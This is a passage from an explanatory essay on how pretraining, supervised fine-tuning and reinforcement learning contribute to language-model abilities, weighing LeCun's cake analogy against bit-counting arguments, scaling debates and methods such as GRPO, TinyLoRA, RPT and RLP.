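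GRPO's formula may explain this. The fine-tuned model tended to make the same mistake every time. On 95 of the 160 harder puzzles it had not mastered, its three test attempts earned identical scores, and GRPO can't learn from equal scores. The experiment was also tiny, with 60 RL steps and 7,680 attempts, about one seven-hundredth as many attempts as R1-Zero. Its worked answers were perfect because the program that generated the puzzles also generated the answers. Nobody has such answers for problems that people can't yet solve, so supervised training on them is not an alternative to RL there.

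Yue and colleagues also report a result that favours the icing. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written answers, can add ways of reasoning that the base model lacked. DeepSeek also found that small models learned more from R1's answers than from doing RL themselves.

All of these results fit the order of the cake's layers. If a base model never solves a problem, GRPO gets 16 equal failures and has no differences to learn from, so RL needs pretraining to supply some successes first. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert says the evidence suggests that base models became good enough for RL on reasoning only from about 2024.

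### How much prediction explains

Laboratories measure the quality of pretraining by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported how its models' perplexity on the company's internal code had changed over time. The evaluation group METR calculated from those data that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Pretraining was therefore improving quickly while RL budgets grew.

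At the end of that month, OpenAI's leaders proposed perplexity as a measure for agreed limits on AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that limits on it would push laboratories towards more RL. He published data on Anthropic's models with the post. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. In his post, Kaplan credits RL and better algorithms with extending what these models can do.

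R1-Zero's results support Kaplan's objection. Its base model had a fixed perplexity, yet RL raised its AIME score fivefold. Better prediction gives RL a stronger starting model, but two models that predict equally well can still differ greatly in ability.

### Whether this is the cake LeCun meant

Lambert has revised his reading as RL has grown. In *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, a December 2024 issue of his newsletter, Interconnects, he wrote that LeCun's view "seems to have been right" and asked whether RL might outgrow the cherry. In his textbook, he now calls RL a "load-bearing component" of the most advanced models. In his lecture, he says RL "may be more than just the cherry in compute" for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, though he thinks the cake still describes the shape of training.

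Mundt, Ovalle and colleagues (2025), in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, extend the analogy to who supplies the ingredients, who owns the ovens and who judges the taste. They use it to ask who gets to take part in building AI, and have little interest in how the layers rank.

LeCun has not treated the success of language models as a vindication. At the NeurIPS conference in late 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, he advised researchers to abandon RL and generative models, a category that includes language models. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Yann LeCun Cherry-picks Reinforcement Learning*, he explained that the advice was for people seeking machines with common sense, and that anyone interested in applications could keep using generative models. In March 2025 he said that he was "not so interested in LLMs anymore", and at the end of that year he left Meta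 to found a company that builds predictive models of the physical world.

He argues that text is too small a part of what there is to predict. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly 50 times the amount of text used to train a large language model. Like the raw video frames on his slide, that figure includes a lot of repetition, and it doesn't show how much of the visual signal a learner needs. But it makes clear that LeCun meant the cake to be a model of the world that a child sees, which pretraining on text provides only indirectly.

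## Counting the bits again, 2025 and 2026

LeCun counted bits per sample, mostly for pictures and video. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord redid the count for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Laboratories were moving their budgets towards RL at the time.

Ord counted the bits a model can learn from each token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much per token at the start of pretraining. The figure falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it can also use the preceding text. It stays near 3 for most of the training. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 had about $10^{12}$ parameters and was trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens. At 32 bits per parameter, that gives the network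 about 3 bits of storage per token. The close match is partly luck, since OpenAI has published neither number and 16-bit parameters would halve the result.

In RL, the model gets feedback only after writing a whole attempt. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and a later version used 23,000, so Ord put a typical episode at more than 10,000 tokens. If the reward records only success or failure, the model gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an episode would run to a million tokens and again provide at most one bit. Pretraining's 3 bits per token is 30,000 times the first rate and 3 million times the second.

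A token of text holds only a few bits, not millions, like the missing words in LeCun's example. Pretraining supplies more bits than RL because every token provides feedback. Ordinary text supplies about 30,000 bits per 10,000 tokens, while an RL attempt of the same length supplies one bit. Supervised fine-tuning is also next-token prediction, so a worked answer gives roughly as many bits per token as a web page. The density of the feedback therefore no longer explains why the cake ranks above the icing, though there are far fewer worked answers than web pages.

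Ord warned that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, though he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. He also pointed out that much of what a model learns in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Seeing the answer or hearing a verdict

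Even one bit per attempt is generous, because a verdict carries a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. Suppose that the answer to a question is a single token, to which the model gives probability $p$. If training shows the model the answer, the information it receives is

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits.}$$

If the model has to guess and hears only whether it was right, $p$ is its pass rate. A success then carries $-\log_2 p$ bits and a failure $-\log_2(1-p)$, so the average is

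$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

An untrained model that picks among 100,000 tokens starts in the top row, where the answer carries about 90,000 times as much information as a verdict does on average. A correct guess would carry the same 16.6 bits as the answer, but the model would need 100,000 guesses on average to make one. Its pass rate has to rise a thousandfold, to 1 in 100, before the average verdict carries close to a tenth of a bit. RL therefore depends heavily on pretraining to supply some successes first.

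The bottom row makes it look as if RL teaches more than the answer does once the pass rate is above one half. But the two columns measure different things. The middle column gives the surprise of one particular answer, the one that the model already expected, while the right-hand column averages over success and failure. For a fair comparison, both have to be averages over the model's own uncertainty. If $p$ is the chance that its guess is right, seeing the answer gives on average

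$$h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{other}} \text{ bits,}$$

where $H_{\text{other}}$ is the uncertainty that would remain about the answer if the guess were wrong. Take a pass rate of 9 in 10, with ten equally likely alternatives sharing the remaining tenth. Seeing the answer then gives 0.80 bits, compared with 0.47 for the verdict. With only one alternative, the two are equal. A verdict can never be worth more, because anyone who has seen the answer can also mark the guess.

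### Why so few bits go so far

Yet RL does work on language models, often within a few hundred steps. One explanation is that its few bits all concern the task. A reward for a correct proof, for example, depends only on the proof. Pretraining adjusts the network to all the bits in a page of text, but most of them concern wording, names and other details that have little to do with whether the model could solve a problem. UNREAL's earlier poor results from reconstructing the screen fit this explanation.

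The other half of the explanation is that a pretrained language model has already learned the language and much of the mathematics, so a small change in its behaviour may be enough. A program that learns Atari games by RL alone has to learn everything from its rewards, including how to see, and it needs enormous amounts of play. By the same argument, RL could not teach a network English from scratch, because that takes far more bits than the rewards supply.

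This account understates the noise in the rewards. A single reward for a 10,000-token attempt doesn't identify which steps mattered, and GRPO reinforces the useless steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones. It takes many attempts to separate the steps that help from those that were merely present.

If RL supplies so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few parameters. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each of the network's weight matrices $W$ and trains only a small addition to it:

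$$W' = W + BA.$$

At rank 1, the smallest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In RL on two sets of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned as well with a rank-1 addition as when the researchers trained the whole network. They had predicted this from the bit count, since 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits and the addition had 3 million parameters. In supervised training, small additions fell behind once the dataset was too large for them.

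By the same calculation, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits, about as many as three or four of the raw frames in LeCun's slide. This limit is too high when a question has only one correct answer. Sixteen attempts at such a question can show at most which of 16 answers is correct, or that none is. Those are 17 possibilities, so the attempts provide at most $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits rather than 16.

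Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, combines fixed random matrices with directions already present in the network's weights. It trains only the few numbers that set the mixture, and many layers can share them. Training 13 such numbers with RL raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%. The 13-number RL run had about 90,000 attempts to learn from, and everything it learned had to fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

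Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to store under each method. Features of an attempt that affect success correlate with the reward, and the others cancel out as the model makes new attempts. Nothing in a worked answer shows which features matter, so the model has to learn its incidental wording too.

Some of the gain on GSM8K may have little to do with reasoning. The same model's score before any RL is 76% in one set of experiments and 88% in another, where the researchers quote another group's result. A difference that large suggests that the form of the question or answer matters a lot. The harder tests are better evidence, and across six of them, including GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training the whole network. But Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models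 for the same performance, and the researchers suspect that Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. They suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer answers.

### A worked case of rare good answers

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) built a task in which a change of style is what the model needs. The input is a string of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some training examples give only the answer, but learning to multiply 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard for a neural network. Other examples first give the running product after each number, which makes every step easy.

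Let $q$ be the share of examples that show the steps. After pretraining, the model writes out the steps with probability $q$ and gets the answer right. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. But if it always picks the most likely next token, as users often want, it never writes out the steps when $q$ is below one third. After the first number, the model gives probability $2q/(1+q)$ to continuing and $(1-q)/(1+q)$ to stopping, so stopping is more likely when $q < 1/3$. With $q$ at one quarter, a model that had seen nearly 13 million examples still did no better than chance.

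RL solves this quickly. The simplest version keeps the correct attempts and trains on them. This keeps all of the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. If 1% of the answers are long at first, the odds are 1 to 99. After six rounds they are 64 to 99, or 39%, and the model starts to write out the steps every time. The model learns from the verdicts which of two habits to use, not how to multiply, and learning this takes very few bits.

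Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model and found the same pattern in transformers, the networks behind language models. They also found an exception in an experiment where a network had to multiply seven-digit numbers and only a tenth of its examples showed the working. The network failed to learn the long method in all three runs, so RL had nothing to amplify. With five-digit numbers and more worked examples, RL raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from about zero to 100%. Someone who saw only those answers would conclude that RL had created the ability, which is one reason the dispute over latent abilities is hard to settle.

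The theory assumes that pretraining data contain correct, detailed solutions, however rare. This is plausible for school mathematics but much less so for problems that nobody has solved. When the researchers trained Llama models on GSM8K, the model trained with RL soon matched the one trained on full solutions to every problem, then surpassed it with answers unlike those in the examples. They attribute the later gains to what Llama had learned in its original pretraining.

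### How fast the returns to RL fall

The number of bits per attempt does not determine how much a laboratory gains from a larger RL budget. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord tried to estimate this gain from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In one chart, using 100 times as much computing for RL raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. In the other, using 100 times as much for inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer, raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much RL computing. A later chart is consistent with this estimate, as the score rose from 26% to 88% when RL computing increased 10,000 times from o1 to o3.

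Ord argued that scaling up RL had still been good value because it started as such a small share of training costs. Raising RL spending tenfold, from 1% of the pretraining cost to 10%, increases the total by less than a tenth. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord expected "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which RL would no longer bring cheap gains.

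Epoch AI objected that Ord was reading slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on their axes. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one comparison at a much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in computing. The cost of running a model can also fall. In April 2025, one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, a newer model used 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total price still fell to about a third. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve.

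There is also a gap between Ord's two arguments. He wrote that the poor scaling of RL "fits with" its poor supply of information, but a constant disadvantage can't make a line less steep. Suppose that performance after pretraining with computing $C$ is $a + b\log_{10} C$, and that RL needs 10,000 times as much computing for the same effect. Then RL gives

$$a + b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b\log_{10} C.$$

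The line moves down by $4b$ and keeps its slope. To flatten it, the disadvantage has to grow during training.

Longer answers could increase the computing each step needs. R1-Zero's average answer lengthened fairly steadily, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If the computing per step rises in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the total rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much computing allows only ten times as many steps. This would halve the slope. Ord's rough comparison with pretraining implies a slope only a third as steep, so longer answers would explain only part of the difference.

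The evidence from 2026 for Ord's forecast is mixed. RL budgets reached the level where further increases become expensive, at least for Cursor's Composer 1.5. But Ord also thought that pretraining had stalled, and at OpenAI it has since sped up. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than ten times the computing that Ord assumed for the pretraining behind o3, and according to Kaplan, part of their abilities comes from better algorithms. Ord's extrapolation did not allow for these kinds of improvement.

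In his October article, Ord also predicted that RL would produce deep but narrow skills and fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. This is harder to check because laboratories have extended RL to many more kinds of task, so a new model's broad range of skills may come from broad training and not from skills carrying over from one task to another.

### A cake made of cherries

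Some researchers have tried to get around the shortage of rewards by applying RL to ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called RPT. The paper's opening picture shows LeCun's cake, with the cherry on top, beside a "cherry cake" that has cherries all through it.

1. A small model goes through the text and picks out the tokens that are hard to predict.
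2. For each of these, the main model reads the preceding text and makes eight attempts at the next token, reasoning at length before each guess.
3. A guess earns 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO makes the reasoning that led to correct guesses more likely.

Any text can therefore supply checkable questions without people having to write them. As with Hindsight Experience Replay, the extra rewards come from data the learner already had.

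The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by training on R1's answers, and trained it further on 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. On the hardest tokens in a held-out set, the trained model predicted 23.8% correctly. The original model got 20.4% when it predicted directly but only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so much of the training went into teaching it to reason usefully about an unfamiliar task. The trained model also improved on other tests, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

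For each token it learns from, RPT may generate eight attempts of up to 8,192 tokens each, or 65,536 in all, while ordinary pretraining processes the token in one pass. RPT also discards information, because it uses the known token only to mark each guess right or wrong. In return, the model practices reasoning, which ordinary prediction doesn't reward directly. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and began with a model that could already reason.

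NVIDIA's researchers kept more of the information. In the method that Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe, the model writes a short line of reasoning $c$ before the next token $x$, and the reward is

$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{context}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{context}),$$

where $\bar{p}$ comes from a slightly older average of the same model that predicts without reasoning. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is in bits. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from one eighth to one half, it earns 2. In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' example, the model works out that a passage is about how plants make food and so expects the word "sunlight". Reasoning that helps a little now earns a little, where RPT would give it nothing unless the final guess was right.

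This method also takes a lot of computing. Processing 170 million tokens with RLP took as much computing as 6 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining, even though the researchers rewarded only one token per document. But with the same amount of computing, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science tests after RLP, compared with 38.0% after additional ordinary pretraining. RLP also outscored RPT at equal computing, 42.9% to 35.7%.

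Later training removed much of RLP's advantage. RLP raised a 12-billion-parameter model's average from 42.8% to 61.3%, but this 18.5-point gap shrank to 2.8 points after both versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. The usual icing and cherry could also supply most of what RLP had added to this model.
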